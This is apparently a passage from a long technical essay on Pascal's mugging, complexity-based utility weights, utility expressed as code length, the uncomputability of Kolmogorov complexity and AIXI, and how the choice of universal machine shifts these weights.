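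Setting f(k) = k gives the infinite sum in Tadaki's theorem. This sum is essentially the entropy of the universal distribution, the average number of bits needed to identify an outcome drawn from it.

The infinite total comes from outcomes that look like sequences of random coin tosses. Together, the outcomes of length n have a weight of about 2^-K(n), and most of them have a complexity of about n or more. If n is very large but has a short description, the agent again faces an enormous utility at a modest probability, as in the original mugging.

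The stranger can exploit this by threatening to toss a coin 3^^^^3 times and use the results to determine every detail of an enormous population's suffering. Nobody can describe the outcome in advance, but its complexity will almost certainly be close to 3^^^^3. Unlike Dai's search, this threat doesn't require anyone to compute a utility. It works against any agent whose utility is near the ceiling for typical outcomes of this kind.

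Komponisto's assumption that more copies of a good life are never worse gives a better result. Suppose that outcomes differ only in the number of copies, and that utility is as high as this assumption and the ceiling allow. A computer can approximate the total of the weights 2^-K(n) from below, but it cannot determine how close it is. Given the first j binary digits of the total, it can stop when its sum reaches them. The numbers larger than any it has counted then have a combined weight below 2^-j.

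The largest number counted takes only slightly more than j bits to specify, which puts a low upper limit on the utility of that number and every smaller one. The probability that utility exceeds K(one) by much more than j is therefore below 2^-j, and the expected utility is finite. But the same limit makes the agent almost indifferent to extra copies, as in the example of the planets.

### Which priors give a finite expectation

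In 2009, de Blanc suggested setting utility equal to Kolmogorov complexity. This gives a finite expected utility under his example prior, which weights the ith program in proportion to 2^-i. The ith program's output has a complexity of at most about log i + 2 log log i bits, plus a constant. For the millionth program, this bound is about 30 bits plus the constant, while the weight is proportional to 2^-1,000,000, so the sum converges very quickly.

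A much gentler change to the universal prior is also enough. With weights of 2^-1.01K, each term in the sum is

K × 2^-1.01K = (K × 2^-0.01K) × 2^-K.

The bracketed term is at most about 53, and the weights 2^-K sum to at most 1, so the whole sum is at most about 53. (Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 only multiplies this bound by a constant.) De Blanc's main theorem implies that no such change helps if utility is unbounded and computable.

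The expected complexity of an outcome is never less than the entropy of the prior, so an agent that values complexity itself needs a prior with finite entropy.

An agent that uses even the gentle version can't properly believe in fair coins. A typical record of 10,000 tosses has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, so the extra 1% makes it about 2^100 times less probable than under the universal prior. The agent would expect a long run of tosses to settle into a pattern or stop.

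Applying the steeper weights to hypotheses does not avoid this if some hypotheses involve chance. "A coin lands 3^^^^3 times" is a short hypothesis, but it almost guarantees a very complex outcome, so the expected utility becomes infinite again. De Blanc's example avoids the problem because his hypotheses are computable functions, which involve no chance.

### Bounded utility and the leverage penalty

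A commenter disagreed with komponisto, arguing that only an agent with a bounded utility function can resist every kind of mugging. If no outcome is so bad that you would pay $5 to avoid a 10^-100 chance of it, then no outcome is more than 10^100 times as bad as losing $5. Komponisto replied that some outcomes might be bad enough to justify the payment, but that a stranger's words can't raise their probability to 10^-100.

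The commenter then imagined an outcome with a utility of 10^750 and a prior probability of 10^-1000. Evidence raises the probability to 10^-500, which makes the expected utility 10^250. Komponisto was willing to pay in that case, since raising a probability by a factor of 10^500 takes a great deal of evidence. The commenter pointed out that it takes only 1,661 bits, and komponisto answered that only another 1,661 bits would then raise 10^-500 to even odds.

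This exchange assumes a much looser ceiling, which komponisto accepted at that point in the discussion. The looser ceiling lets utility grow as fast as the reciprocal of the prior probability. Under the original ceiling, a prior probability of 10^-1000 corresponds to about 3,322 bits, so the outcome's utility could be only about 3,322 units, and so the evidence would make no practical difference.

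A bounded utility function always gives a finite expectation, but the complexity ceiling does not. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent might one day reach its bound, after which every action would be equally worthless and it would have no reason to act. This objection applies to a hard cap but not to a utility that keeps approaching its bound without reaching it. The essay's other objection is harder to answer. If the agent later becomes capable of more pleasure, or the population it serves grows, the original bound may be too low, but a bound high enough to avoid this may fail to prevent muggings.

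The economist Robin Hanson's remedy, a leverage penalty of about 1/N, changes the agent's beliefs rather than its utility. *Pascal's Muggle* extends the penalty from people to any causal elements of a world, so it also covers threats against things that make no decisions.

A penalty that sets the probability of saving N lives at 1/N has to be used together with a complexity penalty. On its own, it makes each offer worth one expected life, so infinitely many offers are worth infinitely many lives. With both penalties, each offer contributes only about its complexity weight, so the total is finite.

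The proportional penalty also has an advantage in bargaining. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* observes that if belief falls faster than the promised reward rises, an agent that refuses to pay $20 for one large promise may accept 2,000 small promises at a penny each, even though the total payment and reward are the same. An agent that applies a penalty of 1/N treats both deals alike.

The penalty makes large claims so hard to establish that it can also interfere with ordinary science. Yudkowsky describes a physicist who rejects a simple, well-confirmed theory of dark energy because, if it were true, humanity's descendants could create 10^(10^100) people. The penalty is less troublesome on the scale of the known universe. He estimates a prior probability of about 10^-68 that the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived would be responsible for 10^80 centuries of future life. Overcoming that prior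 takes only about 226 bits of evidence, which ordinary experience supplies quickly.

Evidence far too weak to make the stranger's claim believable can still affect what the agent does, even when the claim involves 3^^^3 lives. Suppose the stranger opens a fiery gap in the sky, which is a billion times more likely if the story is true. The story's probability rises from 1/3^^^3 to 10^9/3^^^3, so paying five dollars saves a billion lives in expectation. The agent pays while remaining almost certain that the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this unsatisfying and says he would instead reconsider the prior that made the event seem so improbable.

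A complexity ceiling has the opposite effect here. The agent can become convinced that the stranger will kill 3^^^3 identical people, but it must then regard their deaths as hardly worse than a far smaller number of identical deaths.

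## Utility written as a code length

Under the complexity ceiling, a longer description permits more utility, whereas johnswentworth assigns shorter descriptions to better outcomes. Such a code exists for any utility function over finitely many outcomes, and an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the expected length of the world's description in that code. In the essay's example, a builder turns piles of lumber into a house. If the code has short words for worlds that contain a house and long words for worlds that don't, building the house shortens the description of the world.

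### From utilities to code lengths

Choose a positive number a, the exchange rate between utility and bits, and define a probability distribution M by

P(x|M) = 2^(u(x)/a) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^(u(x)/a) over all outcomes. Since an ideal code length is −log P, the length of x under M is

L_M(x) = log Z − u(x)/a,

which rearranges to

u(x) = −a × L_M(x) + a × log Z.

The last term is the same for every outcome, so an action's expected utility is a constant minus *a* times the expected code length of its outcome. The action with the highest expected utility is therefore the one with the shortest expected code length.

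Here are three outcomes with a = 1, for which Z is 13:

| Outcome | Utility | 2^u | Probability under M | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 3 | 8 | 0.615 | 0.70 |
| middle | 2 | 4 | 0.308 | 1.70 |
| worst | 0 | 1 | 0.077 | 3.70 |

(The lengths can be fractions because a code that encodes many outcomes together can come as close to these averages as one likes.)

Suppose one action brings about the middle outcome for certain and another gives an even chance of the best and the worst. Their expected utilities are 2 and 1.5, and their expected code lengths are 1.70 and 2.20 bits. The first action is better on both measures, since its expected utility is half a unit higher and its expected code length is half a bit shorter.

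The choice of a doesn't affect the ranking. With a = 1/2, the code lengths become 0.34, 2.34 and 6.34 bits. This doubles every gap but changes no decision. The number of bits between a good outcome and a bad one is therefore as arbitrary as the unit of utility.

### Entropy and divergence

Let Q be the distribution over outcomes that an action produces. Its expected code length splits into two parts:

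expected length = H(Q) + D(Q‖M).

The entropy H(Q), the average length under the best code for Q, measures how unpredictable the action leaves the world. The divergence D(Q‖M) is the average number of extra bits from using M's code instead, and it is zero only if Q equals M. The essay has the two distributions in the reverse order, as the reviewer Leon Lang noticed, which makes the divergence infinite for any action that rules out an outcome.

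| Action | Expected utility | Entropy | Divergence from M | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best for certain | 3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| the same chances as M | 2.46 | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| middle for certain | 2 | 0 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| even chance of best and worst | 1.5 | 1 | 1.20 | 2.20 |

johnswentworth describes a utility maximiser as trying to make the world look like M. The table shows why this needs care. An action that reproduces M exactly has no divergence at all, yet the agent would rather make the best outcome certain. The even gamble is also closer to M than the safe action is, and the agent still turns it down. A commenter pointed out that an agent with full control over the world would simply drive the entropy to zero. johnswentworth answered that the divergence still determines which outcome the agent makes certain.

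The description becomes accurate if every action has the same entropy, which one can arrange by including the sources of randomness in the outcome. Suppose a coin is tossed whichever action the agent takes, the gamble depends on the toss, and the outcome includes its result. M gives heads and tails equal probability. The safe action and the gamble now each have an entropy of 1 bit, and their divergences are 1.70 and 2.20, in the same order as their expected lengths.

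Lang also raised an old puzzle for theories on which the brain only tries to predict its input, which is why people don't sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. An agent that minimised entropy alone might stay there. The divergence gives it a reason to leave if M assigns dark rooms a low probability. Other commenters observed that the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference contains the same quantity. Friston also turns utilities into a distribution by exponentiating them. His full objective adds a term for the information the agent expects to gain, and without that term it reduces to expected utility.

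### Short by construction

Writing utility as a code length doesn't give an agent a reason to prefer simple outcomes. The utilities determine the code, and the length of the shortest program for an outcome doesn't affect it. Good outcomes therefore have short code words by construction, and an agent with the opposite preferences would have a code with the shortest word for the worst outcome in the table.

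The commenter Sonata Green tested this idea with the goal of building a wall for keeping pigeons, with as many cubbyholes as possible. Every extra hole makes the wall more complicated, because there are more ways to arrange the holes. johnswentworth replied that the code can give smooth walls even longer codewords.

The two measures can differ enormously. For example, a collector might want one particular record of a million coin tosses and care about little else. The record's Kolmogorov complexity is about a million bits, but its code word under M may be shorter than one bit. This doesn't contradict the rule that K(x) is at most L(x) plus a constant for the decoder, because the decoder has to describe what the collector wants, and that description includes the million tosses.

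The resemblance to minimum description length is also limited, because a statistician using that principle looks for a model that compresses a given set of data, while this agent changes the world and keeps its model fixed.

### Utilities with no upper limit

Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that many utility functions have no maximum. Someone who values paperclips, or pleasure minus pain, can always imagine a better world. But no code word is shorter than zero bits, so an agent that minimises bits must have a best possible world. Green's version uses whole-number lengths, so if a wall with no cubbyholes has a 1,000-bit code word and every added hole must shorten it, no shorter length is left for the 1,001st hole.

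Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more utility is bigger, so it takes more bits to describe before the agent acts. If at most 10 paperclips are possible, the original world might take 100 bits to describe and the perfected one 1 bit. If 10^100 paperclips are possible, the original world might take 10^101 bits, and the perfected one still takes 1. This answers the objection whenever the number of possible outcomes is finite.

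johnswentworth handles infinitely many outcomes by taking a limit. Suppose the world can hold fewer than n paperclips, each worth one unit, and a = 1. The code word for X paperclips then has almost exactly n − X bits. If n is 1,000, ten paperclips take 990 bits and eleven take 989. If n is a million, they take 999,990 and 999,989. Both lengths go to infinity as n grows, but the gap stays at one bit, so johnswentworth drops Z and keeps only the differences.

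This step leaves the agent's choices unchanged, but the result is no longer a code length. The numbers 2^(u(x)/a) now sum to infinity, which violates Kraft's inequality, so M is no longer a probability distribution. The quantity −u(x)/a is just utility with its sign reversed and a new unit. Bounding utility from above isn't enough to prevent this, because if every whole number of paperclips is worth exactly 1, the sum is still infinite. If an agent's expected utility was already infinite, its expected number of bits diverges too, so the new notation doesn't help.

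### An equivalence that fits every preference

Even where the code exists, knowing that an agent shortens descriptions under some code tells us only that it maximises some utility function. This is because any preferences that a utility function can represent over finitely many outcomes have a matching M.

A commenter called localdeity also argued that the equation holds only in a degenerate sense that "can't imply much". Suppose the world has 2^100 possible states, and someone hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Picking out one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, so this person can get everything they want by narrowing down the world by less than half a bit. johnswentworth considers this an advantage of the theory, because it correctly reflects that the target is large and easy to hit.

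But the number of bits is a poor guide to difficulty. Typing 100 chosen digits takes a minute and narrows the possibilities by a factor of 10^100. Becoming a trillionaire is much harder, yet it narrows one's possible wealth by a factor of only about 10^12. Filling the top row of a set of shelves with ten heavy rocks also takes more work than filling the bottom row, though the two arrangements are equally specific. johnswentworth answered that energy spent on the rocks is no longer available for other purposes, so the outcome should include the energy. localdeity replied that the same energy could turn either one huge die or a thousand small ones to chosen faces, and these outcomes differ greatly in bits.

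To make predictions, the theory would need a restriction on M that doesn't come from the agent's own choices. johnswentworth hopes that the information-theoretic form will lead to theorems about what kinds of system become agents. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 in the comments for one such theorem, which would show that a system able to steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. That theorem would make a prediction about how agents work inside, which the equivalence alone doesn't.

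### Ortega and Braun's conversion

The same construction had appeared more than a decade earlier in *A conversion between utility and information* (Ortega and Braun, 2009), which derives reward as a function of probability from three requirements. Rewards must be real numbers, more probable events must have higher rewards, and rewards must add, so that the reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given that one has had the coffee. Because the probabilities of successive events multiply while their rewards add, the reward of an event must be k × log P, where P is its probability and k is a positive constant.

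They also give the exponential formula for turning any utilities with an upper limit into such rewards. Their theorem covers infinite sets of outcomes only if the sum Z is finite. The example of the equally good numbers of paperclips shows why this condition is needed.

The third requirement is the doubtful one. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, warns that the result is not utility in the usual sense. Losing a lottery is far more probable than winning it, but nobody prefers to lose. The requirement makes sense only for events that the system chooses, because their high probability can reveal a preference.

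### A price on leaving the default

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, apply the conversion to an agent for which deciding is itself costly. The agent starts with a default policy p0, which gives the probability that it would choose each option without any deliberation. It then looks for the policy p that maximises

sum over x of p(x) × U(x) − a × D(p‖p0).

Each bit of divergence from the default costs a units of utility. The solution is a policy with p(x) proportional to p0(x) × 2^(U(x)/a).

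If the default gives every option the same chance, this policy is M. johnswentworth's agent treats M as a target and does best by making the top outcome certain, but Ortega and Braun's agent actually chooses at random with M's probabilities, because certainty costs more than it is worth. The three options with utilities 3, 2 and 0 show the effect of the price:

| Price a | Chances of best, middle, worst | Expected utility | Bits of divergence | Utility after cost |
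|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.1%, 34.5%, 24.4% | 1.92 | 0.03 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 61.5%, 30.8%, 7.7% | 2.46 | 0.35 | 2.12 |
| 1/2 | 79.0%, 19.8%, 1.2% | 2.77 | 0.78 | 2.38 |

At an exchange rate of 1 unit of utility per bit, making the best option certain would take log 3, or 1.58 bits, and leave only 1.42 units after the deduction. As the rate falls to zero, the agent approaches ordinary utility maximisation, and as it rises, the agent sticks to its default. The rate, which made no difference to johnswentworth's agent, now affects every choice.

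The agent does not need to calculate any of this. It can draw an option from its default, accept it with probability 2^((U − 3)/a), where 3 is the highest utility available, and draw again if it rejects the option. With a = 1, it accepts the best option every time, the middle option half the time and the worst option one time in eight. This gives exactly the probabilities in the table. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe such exact sampling without an exhaustive search as one of the theory's main attractions.

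The justification for a penalty per bit comes from physics. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, consider a single gas molecule in a box. Pushing it into one half of the box fixes one bit and takes an amount of work that depends on the temperature. Opening or closing a door or turning a train around also fixes one bit but takes far more energy, so the energy per bit depends on the device.

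It is less clear that thinking takes the same effort for every bit. Ortega tests the idea on a shuffled list of the numbers from 1 to 10, where an agent inspects some entries and picks the largest it sees. The pick averages 5.5 after one inspection, 9.17 after five and 10 after all ten. The divergence from a random pick grows almost in proportion to the number of comparisons, by somewhat under 0.4 bits each. But this depends on the list being short. In a list of a million numbers, 9 comparisons produce about 2 bits of divergence and 999 produce only about 8.5, so later bits take far more comparisons than earlier ones. Ortega acknowledges that the link between information and computing effort remains unproven.

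The default could also include a complexity weight. If p0(x) is proportional to 2^-L(x), the policy is proportional to 2^((U(x) − a × L(x))/a), so the agent subtracts a from an option's utility for each bit of its description. Of the earlier outcomes, B has utility 6 and a one-bit description, and D has utility 20 and a four-bit description. The agent favours B only if a is greater than 14/3, or about 4.67, whereas multiplying utility by the weight favoured B outright. Adding the same number to every utility does not change the policy. A harm of −20 with a four-bit description counts as −24 when a = 1, so the longer description no longer makes the harm count for less.

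However, the penalty applies only to the options the agent selects. When chance determines what follows, the agent puts each action's ordinary expected utility into the formula, and the penalty depends on the length of the plan's description, however complicated the consequences are.

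## Why the exact weights cannot be computed

Anyone who knows the utilities in johnswentworth's construction can calculate the code lengths, but no algorithm can calculate K(x) for every string x.

### The Berry argument

The proof resembles Berry's paradox, a puzzle about names. The phrase "the smallest number not nameable in fewer than twelve words" has only ten words, so it names a number that supposedly has no name shorter than twelve words. The lecture slides *Universal Learning* use a version about strings to explain why K is uncomputable.

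Suppose a program computes K. A second program can then use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity is above n. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have n bits or less, and each prints at most one string. The second program consists of a fixed part, which includes the program for K, and n written in the self-delimiting code. If the fixed part is a million bits long and n is two million, the whole program has about 1,000,031 bits. Yet it prints a string that no program of two million bits or less can print, which is a contradiction. If the program for K is longer, the same argument works with a larger n.

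The same argument limits algorithms that compute only a lower bound on K. Suppose a program gives each string a number that never exceeds the string's complexity, and these numbers have no upper limit. A search for the first string with a number above n would find a string of complexity above n, yet the search would describe that string in about log n bits plus a constant, which is less than n when n is large. This is a contradiction, so any computable lower bound on K must stay below some fixed limit.

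It follows that no algorithm can estimate K to within a factor of 100, because dividing its estimates by 100 would give a correct lower bound on K that grows without limit. No algorithm can estimate the weight 2^-K to within any fixed factor either, because that would determine K to within a fixed number of bits.

### Programs that are still running

Trying every program, starting with the shortest, until one prints x is not a reliable way to compute K(x), because some programs never stop. Suppose that a 40-bit program prints x, and that a 25-bit program has run for a trillion steps without stopping. If the 25-bit program eventually prints x and stops, K(x) is at most 25, but if it runs forever, it has no effect on K(x). Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

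A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. With such an oracle, K would be easy to compute in principle. We could discard the programs that never stop, run the others, and take the length of the shortest one that prints x.

Conversely, anyone who could compute K could solve the halting problem. For each string of 1,000 bits, they would compute K, then run all programs K bits long until one prints the string. Let T be the most steps any of these successful programs took. Then every program of 500 bits or less that ever stops must do so within T steps.

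To see why, suppose that one of them stopped later. By running it and counting its steps, we would get a number larger than T. If we ran all other programs for that many steps, up to the greatest length that a 1,000-bit string could need, we would find the exact complexity of every 1,000-bit string. We could then print the first one with a complexity of at least 1,000. But this procedure is itself a description of that string, made up of the 500-bit program, about 18 bits for the number 1,000, and a fixed part. If the fixed part is under 480 bits, the description is shorter than 1,000 bits, which is impossible. (If it is longer, the argument needs longer strings.)

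### What search and proof can establish

A search can still find upper bounds on K(x). The method in *Universal Learning* starts with a program that contains x in full, then runs all shorter programs in parallel, one step at a time. When one of them prints x and stops, its length becomes the new bound, and the search drops every program that is at least as long. The bound eventually reaches K(x), because the shortest program for x stops. But some shorter programs may run forever, so we never know how close the bound is.

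As the bound on K(x) falls, the weight rises towards 2^-K(x). The complexity weight is therefore lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate it from below. But no program can compute how close each approximation is.

Chaitin's 1974 incompleteness theorem also limits what can be proved about complexity. For any formal system of axioms that proves only true statements about complexity, there is a number N such that the system cannot prove K(x) > N for any string x.

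The proof is another version of the Berry argument. A program can go through the system's proofs in order and print the first string that a proof shows to have a complexity above n. If the axioms and the search take 10,000 bits, specifying an n of about that size brings the program to about 10,022 bits. The system therefore cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity much above 10,022. By counting programs, it can prove that nearly all million-bit strings have a complexity close to a million, but it cannot prove this about any particular one. Adding axioms raises the limit by at most roughly the number of bits in the new axioms.

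These limits make it hard for an agent to use complexity weights to dismiss contrived outcomes, because it needs to know that their weights are small. A search for short descriptions only gives a lower bound on an outcome's weight, and the agent usually cannot prove that the weight is extremely small.

### When the ranking keeps changing

Suppose that an agent uses the multiplied rule to choose between outcomes A and B. Each is certain if the agent chooses it, and both have a utility of 8, so the agent should choose the one with the shorter program. It searches for programs and keeps track of the shortest ones so far:

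| Steps of search | Best program for A, in bits | Best program for B, in bits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a thousand | 40 | 44 | A |
| a million | 40 | 35 | B |
| a billion | 31 | 35 | A |
| a trillion | 31 | 35 | A |

After a million steps, B appears to have 32 times the weight of A. After a billion, A appears to have 16 times the weight of B. Nothing changes between a billion and a trillion steps, but a program of 30 bits or less may still be running and later print B. The agent cannot compute a deadline after which it can safely ignore such programs, because the longest time that a program can run before stopping grows faster than any computable function of its length, as the Busy Beaver function does.

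The ranking can change only a limited number of times. Each reversal requires finding a shorter program for A or B, and the lengths, which start at 40 and 44 bits, can fall fewer than 84 times in total. The ranking is therefore limit computable, meaning that the agent's guesses eventually stop changing, but the agent gets no signal that they have.

Even the order of the weights is uncomputable, because no algorithm can always determine which of two strings is more complex, or whether they are equally complex. Suppose such an algorithm existed. It could compare all strings of a million bits and pick the most complex, taking the first if there is a tie. That string has a complexity of at least a million bits, because there are too few shorter programs to print every string of that length. But the algorithm and the number 1,000,000 would describe it in about 30 bits plus a fixed part. If the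 strings are long enough, this description would be shorter than the string's complexity, which is impossible because complexity is the length of the shortest description.

Better estimates can also lead to a worse choice. If the true complexities of A and B are 31 and 35 bits, the agent had the right answer after a thousand steps and the wrong one after a million, even though its estimate for B had become exact and its estimate for A was no worse than before.

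### Forecasting with Solomonoff's prior

We can also approximate Solomonoff's M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^-length whenever one finishes printing x. Forecasts are harder to approximate because the probability that the next symbol after x is 1 is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). Our estimates of both numbers keep rising, so the estimated ratio can go up or down.

Suppose the programs found so far contribute 0.010 to M(x) and 0.006 to M(x1), so the forecast that 1 comes next is 60%. If new programs add 0.010 to M(x) but all continue with 0, the forecast falls to 30%. If the next programs add 0.010 and all continue with 1, it rises to about 53%. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proves that such forecasts are limit computable but cannot in general be approximated by computing estimates that only rise or only fall.

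This would not happen if the probabilities of the possible next symbols always added up to 1. A lower bound of 0.55 on the probability of 0 would then give an upper bound of 0.45 on the probability of 1. But M loses some probability to programs that never print another symbol, so a lower bound on one symbol's probability gives no exact upper bound on the other's.

Leike includes a short proof by Tom Sterkenburg that no program can approximate the forecasts from below. If one could, we could build a sequence that M fails to predict. We would add 1s until the approximation shows that another 1 has a probability above one half, then add a 0, and repeat. Each round ends, because the probability M gives to another 1 rises above one half after a long enough run of them. The whole sequence is computable, so M should eventually predict it almost perfectly. But at each of the infinitely many 0s we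 add, M gives 0 a probability below one half.

Solomonoff's rescaling, which makes up for the lost probability, leaves the forecasts limit computable. The seemingly tidier method of counting only programs that print forever gives a prior that is not even limit computable for some reference machines. This is because running a program, for however long, cannot show that it will never stop printing.

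### AIXI's best action

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whatever the reference machine. If one could, an environment could run it to predict AIXI's actions, give reward 0 as long as AIXI acts as predicted, and give reward 1 at every step after the first deviation.

This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight, such as 2^-1000. As AIXI keeps receiving no reward, its estimate of what its own policy will earn falls towards zero. Deviating is worth at least 2^-1000 on AIXI's scale, where 1 is the best possible value. AIXI will therefore deviate once its estimate falls below this value, which contradicts the assumption that the program predicts its actions.

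Planning ahead is not what makes AIXI uncomputable. If an agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never stops producing percepts, a program can find a policy within any fixed margin ε of the best. For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1 and the reward at step t is multiplied by 2^-t, all the rewards after step 20 add up to less than a millionth, so the program can ignore them when that much accuracy is enough.

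AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to use the universal mixture. Each action's value is a ratio of two numbers that a program can approximate from below, so the value is limit computable. Estimating each value to within ε/2 and taking the action with the highest estimate therefore gives a limit computable policy within ε of the best.

Finding the exact best action is harder because of ties. Ties are no problem when ranking A and B, because program lengths are whole numbers and each estimate eventually reaches its final value. But the value of an action is a sum over infinitely many hypotheses, and its estimates may keep changing forever. However many digits two estimates share, the actions' values may still differ.

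Leike illustrates this with an environment in which action 1 earns the maximum reward at every later step. Action 2 earns the same only if a search succeeds, and that search is one of infinitely many, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the first 20 searches succeed, action 2 is worse by at most about a millionth. But an agent that breaks exact ties in favor of action 2 has to know whether every search succeeds, and even a halting oracle can't always determine that. The difficulty depends on the tie-breaking rule, because an agent that favored action 1 could take it without knowing whether the searches succeed.

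Hutter's original definition of AIXI's value for an unlimited future makes the problem even harder. It counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while another earns 0.01 and lets the interaction continue forever with no further reward. The original definition gives the second action a higher value. Leike and Hutter recommend a recursive definition that counts every reward received, which gives the first action a higher value.

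The table shows what level of oracle is enough to find each policy. A first-level oracle is an ordinary halting oracle, which can compute exactly what is limit computable. A second-level oracle solves the halting problem for programs that can consult a first-level oracle, and so on.

| Agent | Within ε of the best | Exactly the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never ends | none needed | first level |
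| AIXI, counting every reward | first level | second level |
| AIXI, counting only endless histories | second level | third level |

The abstract of Leike and Hutter's paper states that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove this only for the original definition with an unlimited future, on some reference machines. For the recursive definition, they prove that AIXI is uncomputable and that, on some machines, even a policy within a certain margin of the best could be used to solve the halting problem. They don't settle whether the exact policy is limit computable under this definition.

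The margin ε can shrink over time at any computable rate, such as 2^-t, so a nearly optimal policy loses little utility in the long run. But this guarantee applies to the policy that the guesses eventually settle on. An agent that has to act now must use its current guess, without knowing whether that guess is within ε of the best.

### Other utility functions

The pessimistic value that Wyeth and Hutter propose seems more promising, because it is lower semicomputable if the utilities and the agent's beliefs are lower semicomputable and no utility is negative. By their Theorem 16, the value of the best policy is then lower semicomputable too, because a program can work on every policy in parallel and keep track of the highest value found so far.

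This doesn't make the best action computable. Suppose the agent has found lower bounds of 0.60 and 0.55 on the values of two actions. The second may be worth 0.70 and the first only 0.60. To choose between them with certainty, the agent would need an upper bound on the second, and the theorem doesn't provide one. By Leike and Hutter's argument, a choice within ε of the best is limit computable, but again the agent doesn't know when its guess has settled.

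Knowing an upper limit on utility sometimes helps. If no outcome is worth more than 1 and the agent can show that an action's utility is at least 0.97, that action must be within 0.03 of the best. But there may be no action with utility that close to the limit.

The result also depends on the sign of the utilities. If lost probability means death and the possible rewards are 0 and −1, each new program the search finds can only add expected losses. An algorithm can then approximate the value from above but, in general, not from below. Under the ignorance reading, the designer can avoid this by adding a constant to bounded utilities to make them non-negative, without changing any of the agent's choices.

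### Can an uncomputable weight guide a choice?

One reply is that an agent can approximate a standard it cannot compute. Leike and Hutter accept this only for standards that are limit computable and consider any other ideal "useless to guide practical research". Complexity weights are limit computable, but I think this is much more useful when the weight is a probability than when it is part of the agent's values.

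Suppose a forecaster has found only a thousand programs and treats them as the complete list of hypotheses. If one of them is correct and starts with a 2^-20 share of the total weight, a bound like Hutter's limits the forecaster's extra loss, with 20 bits in place of K(μ). The forecaster does well even if it never finds another program, because observations shift weight towards the correct one.

Observations don't correct a weight on outcomes in this way. If the agent chooses B after a million steps of search, it can find out that A was simpler only by searching further. Komponisto overlooks this difference when defending uncomputable utilities on the grounds that probabilities based on complexity are uncomputable too.

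A stricter view is that an agent cannot act on a utility it cannot evaluate. Any machine that must act by a deadline chooses based on the programs it has found by then. We could explain each of its choices using the lengths of those programs, which are computable, without mentioning K.

That is true of each choice, but K can still affect how the agent treats new discoveries. Suppose its utility for an outcome were 8 × 2^-L, where L is the length of the shortest program it has found so far for that outcome. By finding a program one bit shorter for an outcome it had already brought about, the agent would double its utility without changing anything else in the world. It would therefore have a reason to look for shorter descriptions instead of improving outcomes. If its utility were 8 × 2^-K, the agent would only learn from the same discovery that the outcome had been worth more than it thought.

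A designer can remove this incentive without using K by fixing the search in advance, for instance by counting only programs that print the outcome within a set number of steps. The agent can then in principle calculate the weight exactly, and no later discovery can change it.

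## How the choice of language changes the weights

A designer who fixes the search in advance still has to choose a language for the programs. Switching from one universal machine to another changes every K(x) by at most some constant c (the invariance theorem). That change is small relative to a long description, but the weight depends exponentially on the length, so a change of b bits multiplies or divides the weight by 2^b.

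### From bits to factors

Suppose switching machines can change an outcome's complexity by at most c bits, and c is 10. On one machine, outcome X has a complexity of 40 bits and outcome Y has 45, so X has 32 times Y's weight. On another, X may take 50 bits and Y only 35, so Y has 32,768 times X's weight. The ratio between the weights has changed by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. In general, it can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c), because one complexity can rise by c bits while the other falls by c.

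An agent that uses the multiplied rule and assigns X and Y the same positive utility would pick X with the first machine and Y with the second. To pick X with the second machine, it would have to value X more than 32,768 times as much as Y.

Ten bits is optimistic for real programming languages, because c has to cover the length of a whole translator program. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's guess that "reasonable" machines would disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) says that the constant for LISP and Python may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. That is true of complexities but not of weights. If c is 1,000, a complexity of ten million bits changes by at most 0.01%, but the ratio between two such strings' weights can still change by a factor of 2^2000, or about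 10^602.

The definition of a universal machine doesn't limit the size of the constant. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller describes a machine that prints a particular string of a million coin tosses when its input is the single bit 0. If the first bit is 1, the machine runs the rest of the input as an ordinary program. The machine is therefore still universal, and no other string needs more than one extra bit. But the weight of the chosen string rises from about 2^-1,000,000 to 1/2.

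### What evidence can correct

If the weights are probabilities, evidence gradually reduces the effect of the choice of machine, because a hypothesis needs only one extra bit of evidence to make up for each extra bit of length. Hutter's bound on a forecaster's extra loss also grows slowly with complexity. For a world that an informed forecaster could predict perfectly, raising the world's complexity K(μ) from 100 to 110 bits raises the bound from about 139 to about 152.

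*Realism about the external world* (2026) treats a result as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. This works for long-run forecasts, but it doesn't determine whether an agent should choose X or Y when the answer depends on which machine is used.

Evidence also can't separate hypotheses until they make different predictions. In the engineer's example, the program that makes steel lose its strength tomorrow was ten bits longer than the one with the usual laws. On a machine that makes that program 20 bits shorter, the odds are reversed, and no observation before tomorrow can restore them. Hutter's bound limits the total loss from such mistakes but doesn't restrict when they happen.

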